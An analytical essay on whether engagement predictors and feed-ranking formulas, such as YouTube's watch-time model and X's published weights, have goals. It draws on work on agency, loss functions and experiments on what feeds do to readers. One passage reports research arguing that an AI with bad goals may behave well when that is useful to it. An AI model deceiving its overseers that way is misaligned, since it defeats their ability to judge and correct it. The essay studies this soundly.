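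It is less obvious what a retrained feed adapts towards, since its predictor is trained only for accuracy. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning, called actor-critic. The critic is trained to predict how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. Using their method, they find two agents, a critic directed at accuracy and an actor directed at the critic's rating, and neither has reward itself as its goal. A researcher who looks only at actions and their results would instead find one agent, whose goal is reward.

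A feed's predictor is much like the critic, and its ranking formula is much like the actor. Kenton and colleagues warn against a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, because it leads to the conclusion, which they consider plainly wrong, that the system isn't trying to influence reward. If the analogy holds, someone who examined only a feed's predictor could wrongly conclude that the feed isn't trying to influence likes.

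Their paper also discusses a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, which other researchers had proposed as a safer alternative to maximising actual clicks. Engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks, so any change in how people respond to recommendations would alter the model, and through it the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system can still influence people in a goal-directed way.

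### The frozen-model objection

Some people doubt that any of this applies to the models that companies release. The computer scientist Stuart Russell claims in *Human Compatible* that feeds learn to change users' preferences to make users more predictable. zdgroff (2021) asked for evidence of this in a forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* In the discussion, Sam Clarke wrote that it wasn't clear to him that any deployed machine-learning model had goals. He described the model a company releases as just the one that did best at lowering the loss in training.

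The objection is partly right. Once training stops, the model is a fixed function from inputs to forecasts. If the world changes in a way its inputs don't reveal, its forecasts stay the same, so it has no goal by the test in *Discovering Agents*. But companies can keep retraining and replacing the models behind a feed. In that case, the objection applies only to the feed between two updates, while someone who uses the feed for a year experiences many models and the retraining process that connects them.

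The usual reply is to include the updating process in the system under study. Kenton and colleagues consider this inconvenient but important, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make a related point about deployment in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Because recommendations influence users, anyone who chooses which recommender to deploy is implicitly choosing effects on users, whatever one thinks about the model's goals.

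In the forum thread, the user reallyeli suggested dropping the word "intention" and asking why training selects a particular model. Reallyeli guessed that training would select the same model even if extreme political posts did not make people's views more predictable, because those posts also get immediate clicks.

This applies the adaptation test to training, and it can distinguish one goal from another. If the guess is right, the training process adapts to immediate clicks and not to how predictable users become, so a process can have a goal without having the one Russell describes. Reallyeli also proposed a direct experiment in which the algorithm can recommend either a post likely to get a click or a less clickable one that polarises the people who do click. Choosing the polarising post would suggest an aim beyond the next click. The thread contains no results from either test.

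A drawback of counting the updating process as part of the system is that the process usually includes people. A thermostat plus its designers is an agent partly because designers are agents. If a manager reads a report and orders a new ranking formula, the adaptation may show that the company has a goal without showing that its software does. One way to separate the two is to ask which adaptations would still happen if the staff did nothing. A predictor that retrains itself every night would keep responding to readers, but a formula that changes only after a meeting would not.

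### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure such as MEG shows how well a formal model fits a system, and the observer chooses the model. They ask, for example, whether a mouse has the goal of eating this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese right now. Similarly, a feed's goal could be likes, likes this week, or likes from people who will come back, and all three goals would rank most pairs of posts in the same order.

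They also object that MEG assumes one decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. When two mice chase the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Feeds have this problem because people adjust their posts to suit the ranking. A measurement that held the supply of posts fixed would miss the feed's effect on what people write.

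Another of their examples is less damaging. They argue that if there is no cheese, random wandering is as good a strategy as any, so it can't be distinguished from a search for cheese. But MEG scores every policy zero in that case, which seems right.

MacDermott and colleagues already accept that their results depend heavily on the choice of variables, which Kenton and colleagues compare to a frame of reference. Analysts who agree on the outcomes, the policy and the environment will calculate the same MEG, just as people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. So the critique means that the question "does this feed have a goal?" is incomplete until someone names the outcomes, but it doesn't make the measure arbitrary.

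This makes it harder to show that a system has no goals than to show that it has one. A high MEG for likes is evidence of a goal, but a low one doesn't rule out a goal for some outcome that nobody measured. MacDermott and colleagues also caution that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

### Goals inside the model

An alternative is to look inside the model for an internally represented goal, meaning a state that stands for an outcome and steers the model's outputs towards it. If researchers found such a state and altered it, the model should start to pursue something else. This test could reveal a goal that the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show.

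Behavioural tests sometimes include claims about internal states. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems on five observable traits, one of which is purpose. The lowest level of purpose, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, means having no goal representation and behaving purely reactively. A system can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a frozen ranker only reacts to its inputs, but its formula may contain an explicit weight of 3 for replies, which anyone with access to the code can read and change.

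Finding a goal in a trained network is much harder. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They also trained models called probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. But their networks only sorted points into two classes, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems that act on the world.

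*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. It argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with bad goals may behave well when that is useful to it. The paper studies language-model agents, and Rajcic and Søgaard probed toy classifiers, so neither study settles whether the models behind a feed contain goals.

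Researchers looking for a goal inside an engagement predictor would need to distinguish it from ordinary knowledge. They might find an internal state that tracks whether a reader will still be using the app next month, but an accurate predictor could use that state as a clue to what the reader will click today. To count as a goal, the state would have to bias predictions away from the evidence, for example by making the predictor overestimate how often readers will like posts that bring people back to the app.

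## Predicting clicks and watch time

Ordinary training pushes an engagement predictor to fit the evidence, so it is unlikely to have much bias of that kind. The model takes information about the user (what they have watched, liked or skipped), the item (its topic, length and author) and the context (time of day, device). It returns a probability for each kind of behaviour the company wants to forecast.

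*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a recommender in which one neural network picks candidates from YouTube's catalogue and another ranks them. The ranking network predicts engagement, and its training gives some clicks more weight than others. This makes it a useful test case for whether unequal weights give a predictor a preference.

### What log loss rewards

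A click model usually computes a raw score and converts it into a click probability p. When the model is trained with log loss, each click in the training records pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p, and each non-click pushes it down in proportion to p.

Suppose a site showed similar videos to similar people 1,000 times, and people clicked 50 times. If the model forecasts a click probability of 0.05, the clicks push the forecast up by 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 and the non-clicks push it down by 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, so the forecast doesn't change. If the model forecasts 0.10, the clicks push it up by 45 and the non-clicks push it down by 95, so training lowers the forecast.

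The same result follows from the average loss. If people click at a true rate r, the average loss is

L(p) = −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p),

and its slope is (p − r) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below r and positive when p is above r, so the loss has a single minimum, at p = r. With r = 0.05, the loss is 0.199 at the true rate and about 0.215 at either 0.02 or 0.10. The formula contains only the forecast and the click rate. It has no term for whether clicks are welcome, so a company that wanted fewer clicks would train its predictor in exactly the same way. Real models have limited capacity and never fit every case, but log loss gives them no reason to err in the direction of more clicks.

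A predictor is calibrated if people click on 5% of the items to which it gives a 5% chance, and likewise for every other forecast. This is a fairly weak requirement. If half the posts in a feed have a true click rate of 1% and the other half 9%, a model that forecasts 5% for all of them is calibrated but useless for ranking. Log loss does distinguish this model, which has an average loss of 0.199, from one that forecasts each post's true rate, which has an average loss of 0.179.

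Calibration matters less when a feed ranks by a single forecast, because only the order counts. It matters more when a formula adds the chances of different behaviours, or when an ad auction multiplies the chance of a click by a bid. A fair test of accuracy needs data from after the training period. Sun notes that many academic experiments ignore the order of events, which leaks later information into training.

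### Counting clicks by the minute

In 2012 YouTube began to rebuild its service around watch time, according to Fortune (2019). A spokeswoman said the aim was to reduce deceptive "clickbait", which viewers click on but soon abandon. YouTube's 2016 ranking network therefore had to estimate minutes watched, so its engineers modified a click model to do this. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post on the method, explains that the model weights each clicked impression by its watch time and every other impression by 1.

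In the example above, suppose each of the 50 clicks leads to 4 minutes of viewing. The clicks now have a total weight of 200, compared with 950 for the non-clicks. The loss is lowest when the model's odds, p/(1 − p), equal 200/950, or about 0.21. The true average is 200 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.20 minutes each, so the odds are a good estimate of watch time.

If the engineers had measured viewing in seconds, every click would have had a weight of 240. The table compares both versions with an ordinary click model.

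| Weight of each click | Learned probability | Learned odds | True average per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.05 clicks |
| 4 (minutes) | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.20 minutes |
| 240 (seconds) | 0.927 | 12.6 | 12 seconds |

This is a problem for the claim by Bengio and colleagues that artificially doubling the weight of one class gives a classifier a preference. If any unequal weight counted as a preference, the version in seconds would prefer clicks sixty times as strongly as the version in minutes. But if both models fit their data well, they rank videos in the same order and forecast the same viewing time. The weights only change which quantity the model estimates. The learned 0.174 would be far too high as a click forecast, but nobody uses it as one.

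The word "artificially" may make the original remark defensible, since an engineer who doubles the weight of a click has made up the number, whereas watch-time weights are measured. But the test then depends on where a weight came from and how engineers read the output, and neither can be seen in the classifier's learned parameters.

The method does contain a small distortion. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation (2022)* derives the relation

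odds = average watch time / (1 − click rate).

At a click rate of around 1%, the figure the paper gives for YouTube, the odds overstate watch time by about 1%. The error grows with the click rate, so it can change the order of videos. For example, 2% of people might click one video and watch for 10 minutes, while 20% click another and watch for 1 minute. Both videos average 0.20 minutes per impression, but their odds are 0.204 and 0.25, so the second video ranks higher.

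This effect comes from an approximation, though an observer might mistake it for a preference for clicks. Engineers can remove the effect by also counting each clicked impression once as a non-click. In the original example, the odds would then be 200/1,000, or exactly 0.20.

### Whether choosing a target gives the model a goal

Someone still had to choose to predict minutes watched. YouTube could have predicted how satisfied viewers would be, or whether they would regret watching. Its logs do not determine which of these to predict, so the choice looks arbitrary, much like a chess programmer's choice between making a program that tries to win and one that tries to lose. If an arbitrary choice of that kind makes a system goal-directed, a watch-time model might seem to have a goal even though its forecasts are undistorted.

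Companies have changed targets before. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Are We Recommending To?* that the Netflix Prize, a public contest, scored models by how accurately they predicted people's ratings. As people moved to the mobile web, the field switched from ratings to signals such as clicks, scrolling and time spent on an item.

The reasons for such changes can be openly commercial. In the post *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube compared its audience with households that watched several hours of television a day and concluded that it had a lot of growing to do. Fortune reported that the company used its metrics as targets for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay and the design of the recommender.

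The choice also affects what people watch. In another post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube said that views fell by 20% as soon as it added watch time to its recommendations. It also conceded that not all watch time is equal, since people sometimes regret what they stayed up to watch. YouTube now also measures "valued watchtime", using surveys in which viewers rate videos.

Watch time is a poor measure even of interest. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation (2023)* separates a video's average watch time into a part from interested viewers and a part from uninterested ones, both of which depend on the video's length. For example, a one-minute video might interest 60% of viewers, who watch for 0.9 minutes on average while the rest watch for 0.1, giving an overall average of 0.58 minutes. A ten-minute video might interest only 20%,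 who watch for 5 minutes while the rest leave after half a minute, giving an average of 1.4 minutes. A feed that ranks by watch time would put the ten-minute video first, although it interests a third as many people.

*Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network (2025)* warns that fitting watch time directly produces an erroneous recommendation model. The forecast of 1.4 minutes is correct, however, and the error comes from treating it as a measure of interest. The paper surveys several corrections, including D2Q, which groups videos by length and fits a separate model to each group, and CWM, which accounts for the fact that nobody can watch a one-minute video for longer than a minute, however much they like it. Engineers who adopt either method have chosen to estimate interest, and that choice does not follow from the data.

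The choice of loss function sometimes follows from a business aim. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System (2025)* replaces the watch-time-weighted log loss with one based on Tweedie distributions. These allow many exact zeros alongside a spread of positive values, which suits viewing time because most impressions lead to no viewing. The paper's stated focus is maximising revenue through viewing time.

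Even so, the average Tweedie loss, like the average squared error, is lowest when the forecast equals the true average, so an ideal model would make the same forecasts under either loss. The choice of loss affects which mistakes an imperfect model makes. The revenue aim is not part of the calculation.

The same forecasts can serve opposite purposes, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the target is the model's goal. A video site can use predicted watch time to put the most absorbing videos first, and a parental-control app can use the same predictor, without retraining it, to hide the videos that would keep a child watching longest. If the predictor had the goal of increasing watch time, the app would have to work against it, but the app only has to reverse the order of the list.

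The choice of target limits which goals the rest of the system can pursue. A ranking formula that receives only predicted watch time can favour long or short viewing, but it can't favour videos that people will be glad they watched. Scientist AI is meant to estimate the probability of any statement put to it, so its users choose the question. The designers of an engagement predictor choose a few questions before training and often leave out the ones that matter most to viewers. Their choices are good evidence of what the company wants, but only weak evidence about whether the model itself has goals.

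### Records of what the system showed

The training data are less neutral than the loss, because a feed logs reactions only to the posts it displayed, and earlier predictors helped choose those posts.

If 5% of readers would click each of two posts, but the predictor estimates 7% for one and 3% for the other, the feed may show only the first. The next round of training then corrects the overestimate, because only 5% of readers clicked. The other post produces no records, so its underestimate may persist. The predictor fits the data it has, but past rankings determined which data were collected. Operators can reduce the problem by showing some posts at random, though this makes the feed worse for some readers.

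*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats this as a separate condition for safety. Its argument requires that the prior and the dataset serve only to form accurate beliefs. The paper warns that someone could engineer the data collection so that even a perfectly honest forecast steers events towards harm, and its theorems do not cover that case. Feed operators don't usually collect data for that purpose, but they do collect it while trying to hold people's attention. The underestimate of the second post is still not a preference against that post, because a single batch of random impressions would correct the estimate.

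### Sequence models

The networks of 2016 relied heavily on summaries of a user's past that engineers had designed by hand. Many newer recommenders use transformers to process a person's history as a sequence, much as the transformers in chatbots process text. The history might read "cooking video, watched to the end; football clip, skipped", with a code for each item and action. Training still uses a form of log loss, applied to the model's predictions of what comes next in the sequence.

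Meta's generative recommenders place items and actions in one long sequence and predict the action that follows an item. In January 2026, X published code for a feed ranker based on Grok, its sister company's language model. The ranker takes a user's recent engagement as input and outputs separate probabilities for likes, replies, reposts and other responses. These models have far more capacity than their predecessors, but they still predict what someone will do with a given post.

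Sequence methods can also predict continuous quantities. The 2025 survey of watch-time methods describes Generative Regression, which predicts a viewing time as a sequence of parts. For example, 135 seconds could be written as 120 followed by 15. This changes the form of the estimate, but the model still predicts viewing time.

When a model generates recommendations itself, it is harder to say whether it is only predicting. YouTube's PLUM adapts a language model to produce codes that stand for videos, and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built OneRec to generate a list of videos directly. If engineers train such a model only to reproduce what users watched next, its output is a prediction about the user. But once the app displays the corresponding video, the prediction is also the recommendation, with no separate scoring step.

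The choice of training examples then matters more than it does for an ordinary predictor. If engineers keep only the videos that people watched to the end, the model learns which video is likely to come next given that the viewer will finish it. Its recommendations then favour videos people finish, even without a ranking formula that selects for them. The goal comes from the condition that the viewer finishes the video, just as a language model's goal can come from a prompt that gives an agent's aims. OneRec's developers also trained it against a reward model that scores its recommendations, so OneRec does more than predict.

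A larger architecture therefore does not by itself turn a predictor into an agent. It may not make the predictor more accurate either, since Sun cites reviews in which complex neural recommenders often failed to beat simpler, well-tuned ones.

### Testing the predictor for goals

An engagement predictor trained with log loss on a fixed set of records has no goal under the 2025 training-based definition. It also satisfies the 2026 ban on rewarding consequences if the company chooses between versions by their loss on stored data. The same is true of the watch-time model if one reads its odds as an estimate of minutes, apart from the small distortion towards clickable videos. The logs of an ordinary feed are less neutral than the 2026 safety argument requires, but this is a flaw in the evidence and does not reward the model for its effects.

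The Tweedie paper shows how easily a company can start selecting predictors for their consequences. Its evidence for the new loss includes a live experiment in which viewing time and revenue rose. A company that adopts the loss because of that result has done this, even if each training run uses only stored data.

The behavioural tests give consistent results for the predictor on its own. It scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure until something uses its forecasts. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test is more informative because it can be applied to a predictor that the company keeps retraining. If the site ignored the forecasts and showed videos in random order, the forecasts would no longer affect what anyone sees. Unlike the mouse whose choices no longer moved it, the retrained predictor would still adapt to changes in click rates, which means it adapts to stay accurate, not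 to obtain clicks.

A preference for one kind of behaviour over another has to come from whatever uses the forecasts. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the separate component YouTube has for this. It takes predictions of short-term behaviour as input and produces a list of recommendations optimised for long-term user satisfaction.

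## Turning predictions into a ranking

YouTube trains this ranking component too, but the usual version is a formula short enough to write on one line:

score = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

With weights of 1 for both likes and replies, post A in the toy feed scores 0.21 and ranks above post B, which scores 0.13. If the operator raises the weight of a reply to 10, A scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30 and B scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.85. B now ranks first, although the predictor's forecasts haven't changed.

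The weights determine how many likes a reply is worth. Showing B instead of A to a thousand readers loses about 150 likes and gains about 70 replies, so B ranks above A once a reply counts for more than about 2.1 likes (150/70). If the forecasts are right, a post's score is the weighted number of reactions it will draw per reader, on average. Putting the highest score first therefore maximises expected utility in the textbook sense, with the weights defining the utility function. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since doubling them all leaves the order unchanged.

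Weights can also be negative. Suppose a third post, C, has a 0.10 chance of a like, a 0.12 chance of a reply and a 0.02 chance that the reader will block its author. With likes and replies alone, C scores 1.30, more than B. If a block has a weight of −30, C loses 0.60 and scores 0.70, less than B.

At this step, the toy feed breaks the kind of symmetry that Bengio and colleagues used to define a goal. An operator who wanted a quieter site could give replies a weight of −10, which would put A at 0.10 and B at −0.75. The training records determine the prediction that 8% of readers will reply to B, but somebody has to choose whether those replies count for or against it, and either choice is equally available.

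The resulting preference is narrow, because the score counts only reactions to the post itself. If B starts an argument that makes the reader leave the app for the evening, B's score is the same as if the reader had stayed.

A large weight also magnifies the predictor's mistakes. When a reply counts for ten likes, overestimating the chance of a reply by one percentage point raises a post's score as much as overestimating the chance of a like by ten points. A predictor with no preference for argumentative posts could therefore push them up the feed by accident if it overestimates how often people reply to them.

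### Formulas that companies have published

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its feed and, separately, the weights in its ranking formula. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major platform had published such a formula before. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives some of the weights as ratios. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75.

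A reply was therefore worth 54 likes. If a retweet counts as 1 point, post A would score 0.37 and post B about 2.19. Even if every reader were certain to like A, it would score 0.77 and still rank below B.

A reaction contributes its weight times its probability, and replies are much rarer than likes, so the larger weight on replies doesn't mean that they decided most of what people saw. If a typical post were 54 times as likely to get a like as a reply, the two would contribute equally. The ratio does show how many expected likes would offset one expected reply in the ranking, which is the sense of preference that matters here.

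Narayanan points out that Twitter stored the formula separately from the code because engineers adjust it often. The company had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote. Staff set the weights, usually with the help of live experiments.

Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. This multiplier does not depend on how a reader will react, so it adds a commercial preference to the one for engagement. Narayanan warns against reading it as two to four times the reach, and the toy feed shows one reason. With replies weighted 10, doubling A's score from 0.30 to 0.60 leaves A behind B, but quadrupling it to 1.20 puts A first.

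Facebook had made a comparable change five years earlier, in 2018, when it began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", mainly posts that led people to comment and talk to one another. CSMaP quotes a former Facebook data scientist who said Twitter's formula was similar to Facebook's. Facebook's change resembles raising the weight of a reply in the toy feed, and it has the same weakness, because quarrels also produce a lot of comments.

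X released the code of its Grok-based feed on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to release it again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the notes to a version from May, X (2026) describes a model that predicts 15 reactions to each post, including following the author and asking to see fewer posts like it. A post's score is the usual weighted sum of these predictions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

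The feed also lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts that the reader doesn't follow. It then sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, and removes any that its filters classify as spam, violence or the like.

The 15 reactions include dwelling on a post, opening a photo and watching a video. In 2023 Narayanan praised Twitter for apparently leaving dwell time out. He argued that a feed that optimises for such passive signals will promote trashy posts that people can't help looking at but would never share. If X gives dwelling a positive weight, its ranking has moved in the direction he warned about.

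The notes from May contain no numerical weights, but X published those in August 2026, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, that copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of a like. A 1% chance that a reader will copy the link would then add as much to a post's score as a 40% chance of a like. Antipov also reports bonuses for new authors, another term that isn't about the reader.

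X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, but this refers only to the predictor's inputs. People still chose the weights, the bonuses and the rule about repeated authors.

Some researchers nonetheless think the important preferences have moved into the model. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist in Hamburg, compares the January release with older versions. He says the older code openly favoured Musk's posts. In the new system, he argues, Musk doesn't need his programmers to write his worldview into the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform.

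Wiedemann is right that nobody could tell from the weights which posts will benefit, because that depends on what the model has learned about readers. But if angry posts get replies, this raises their ranking only because replies have a positive weight. If X made that weight negative, the same predictions would push those posts down. The formula therefore determines whether the feed shows or hides the posts that the model predicts will provoke people.

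### Ranking search results by links, raters or clicks

A ranking formula doesn't have to use predictions of what people will do. Search engines have used several kinds of score, and only some of them depend on the searcher's behaviour.

Google's original method, PageRank, scores a web page by the links to it. It imagines a surfer who usually follows a random link from the current page and sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there:

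PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

Here N is the number of pages, d is the chance that the surfer follows a link (typically 0.85), L(j) is the number of links on page j, and the sum covers every page j that links to page i. Suppose the web consists of a newspaper, a museum and a blog. The museum and the blog each link only to the newspaper, the newspaper links only to the museum, and nothing links to the blog. The surfer spends about 49% of the time at the newspaper, 46% at the museum and 5% at the blog.

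The score has no term for what searchers do after they see the results, so the calculation would give the same answer if nobody ever clicked on one. In practice the ranking has some influence on its own inputs, because people link to pages they found by searching and some site owners buy links to rise in the ranking.

A second kind of score comes from paid raters, who follow written guidelines to grade how well a page answers a query. Engineers can then compare rankings by a measure such as discounted cumulative gain, which divides each page's grade by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position and adds up the results. If two pages have grades of 3 and 1, putting the better page first gives 3 + 0.63 = 3.63, and the reverse order gives 1 + 1.89 = 2.89.

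The guidelines contain a preference, because their author decided what a good answer is. But the preference is about which pages are at the top, and a page gets no extra credit for keeping somebody searching for an hour. A company can also calculate the measure from stored grades without releasing anything. The 2026 requirements for Scientist AI forbid selecting for effects on users, and a company that chooses between two versions this way doesn't do that.

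Ranking by clicks scores pages on searchers' behaviour, which depends partly on the ranking itself. Suppose a page in third place is clicked by 30% of the people who look at its entry, but only 40% of searchers look that far down. It gets 12 clicks per hundred searches. A page clicked by only 20% of those who look gets 20 clicks if it is in first place, where everyone looks. Raw click rates would therefore keep the less attractive page on top. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each page's clicks by the share of people who look at its entry, which gives 12/0.4 = 30 for the third-place page.

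Even a corrected click score counts some successful searches as failures, because someone who finds the answer in the short extract on the results page has no reason to click. A search engine that ranked purely by clicks would favour extracts that leave the answer out, for the same reason a feed ranked by replies favours posts that people want to argue with.

By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a link-based ranker is much like the program that sorts posts alphabetically. It is perfectly directed at its own ordering, but its score will often be low for any given outcome in searchers' lives. It can still affect searchers a great deal, even if its formula has no term for anything they think or do. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, cite research showing that the order of search results can influence people's behaviour and political beliefs.

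### What feed ranking does to readers

Researchers can measure this influence by randomly assigning people to different feeds. They usually compare a feed ranked by an algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Such an experiment can change what people see, what they believe, or both.

Guess and colleagues published a large experiment of this kind in 2023. Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, they replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content that people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

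Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not reveal the effects of switching it on. They tested this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each already used, and then randomly assigned everyone to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

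Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The two feeds differed in several ways.

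| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes | 40 | 933 |
| Average comments | 145 | 722 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The ranked feed selected posts that drew more engagement, as expected from its formula. The size of the gap in engagement is harder to interpret, since posts the algorithm promotes get more likes partly because it promotes them.

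Switching the algorithm on also changed what people did and thought. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked feed scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an engagement index. Their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index. In the raw data, 40.9% of them held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party, which researchers call affective polarization, did not change.

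Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, which matches the result from Meta. Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and that people kept following them afterwards. Among participants who had moved to the ranked feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than among those who had never switched.

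This part of the evidence is limited because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, and because the shift seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Still, the study found changes in both exposure and attitudes, and it gives a plausible reason why earlier experiments found changes only in exposure.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues doesn't show that the feed had the goal of making people more conservative. It switched the whole algorithm on or off, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the boost for subscribers or anything else in the system. They also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. This suggests the effect was a by-product of ranking by engagement more than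 the result of an instruction from the owner, though both could have contributed.

A researcher could look for a political preference by comparing posts that have the same predicted engagement but different politics. If the feed consistently put the conservative post first, something other than engagement would have to explain it. X's releases make this test easier. The May version includes a small trained model that anyone can run, and ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the August release. Results from such copies might not apply to the much larger system real users see.

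Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts up or down in X's feed if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. This changed affective polarization, which was unaffected when Gauthier and colleagues switched the entire algorithm on or off.

The extension changed a real feed in roughly the way a new weight changes the toy feed. It added a term for hostility, positive for some readers and negative for others, and left X's predictions unchanged. Reordering the posts was enough to change how people felt about their opponents, so choosing weights can mean choosing how to influence readers' attitudes, whether or not anyone at the company thinks of it that way.

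### Whose goal it is

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the feed has a goal. Staff at X chose the weights, presumably because replies and copied links are good for X. On this view the goal belongs to the company, and the feed is its tool, just as a thermostat is a tool for whoever sets the dial.

The sceptic is right that the company controls the weights. If it lowers the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, the feed puts A first the next time someone opens it. The formula can't prevent the change, because all it can do is order posts. The company also remains responsible for the results, because it set the weights and can change them.

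The origin of a goal doesn't settle who has it. A programmer gave the chess program in Bengio and colleagues' example its preference for winning. If a goal belonged only to the person who installed it, no AI that people had built or trained could have one. We would then have defined away the worry about AI agents without changing how the chess program plays.

The company's staff choose the weights, which are a few dozen numbers at most. They don't decide that a particular reader should see post B at nine in the morning, and nobody at the company has read that person's history of likes and replies. If the staff stopped work for a week, the feed would keep finding posts that are likely to draw replies, using the weights they had already chosen. So the feed can pursue replies without the company's further involvement, but the company has to decide that replies are worth pursuing.

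What the formula rewards can also differ from what the company wants. Suppose the company wants people to be glad they opened the app, and it rewards replies because the two usually go together. If the 80 replies to post B are all furious, the company would rather show A, but the formula still ranks B first. An observer would predict this ranking correctly by assuming that the feed's goal was to get replies, but not by assuming that it shared the company's goal. Under the intentional stance, that is a reason to attribute the goal of getting replies to the feed. YouTube had a version of this problem when viewers kept clicking on videos that they soon abandoned.

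A ranking formula contains a criterion for choosing posts, which can differ from what its owners would choose, and it is applied to thousands of posts that they never look at. An ordinary tool such as a hammer can be badly made, but it has no criterion for choosing nails that could differ from the carpenter's.

### Explicit goals in a scaffold

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes a similar view of Scientist AI. It accepts that the whole system may be agentic even though the predictor is not, for instance if the scaffold also consults an untrusted AI agent. The designers want to prevent implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that they never specified. They accept goals in the scaffold if people have written them down and audited them.

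A feed's weights are explicit numbers in a file, such as 27 for a reply, and outsiders have been able to read X's current values since August 2026. They still can't fully audit how X ranks posts. Business Standard reports that X is withholding the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, to keep spammers from exploiting them. Those predictions can also affect what people see.

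The two systems also use their forecasts for different purposes. The 2026 paper gives examples of criteria that a scaffold may use to choose between outputs, such as calibration on stored data, fixed test suites and the predictor's own estimates of harm. The examples don't include ranking posts by how many replies they will provoke. The list is meant to be sufficient for the paper's argument, and the team leaves the requirements for every acceptable scaffold to future work.

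The paper's main example is a guardrail that compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail uses the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, the system withholds it. The paper describes this rule as intentionally sensitive to consequences, and accepts it because it is an explicit safety rule outside the predictor.

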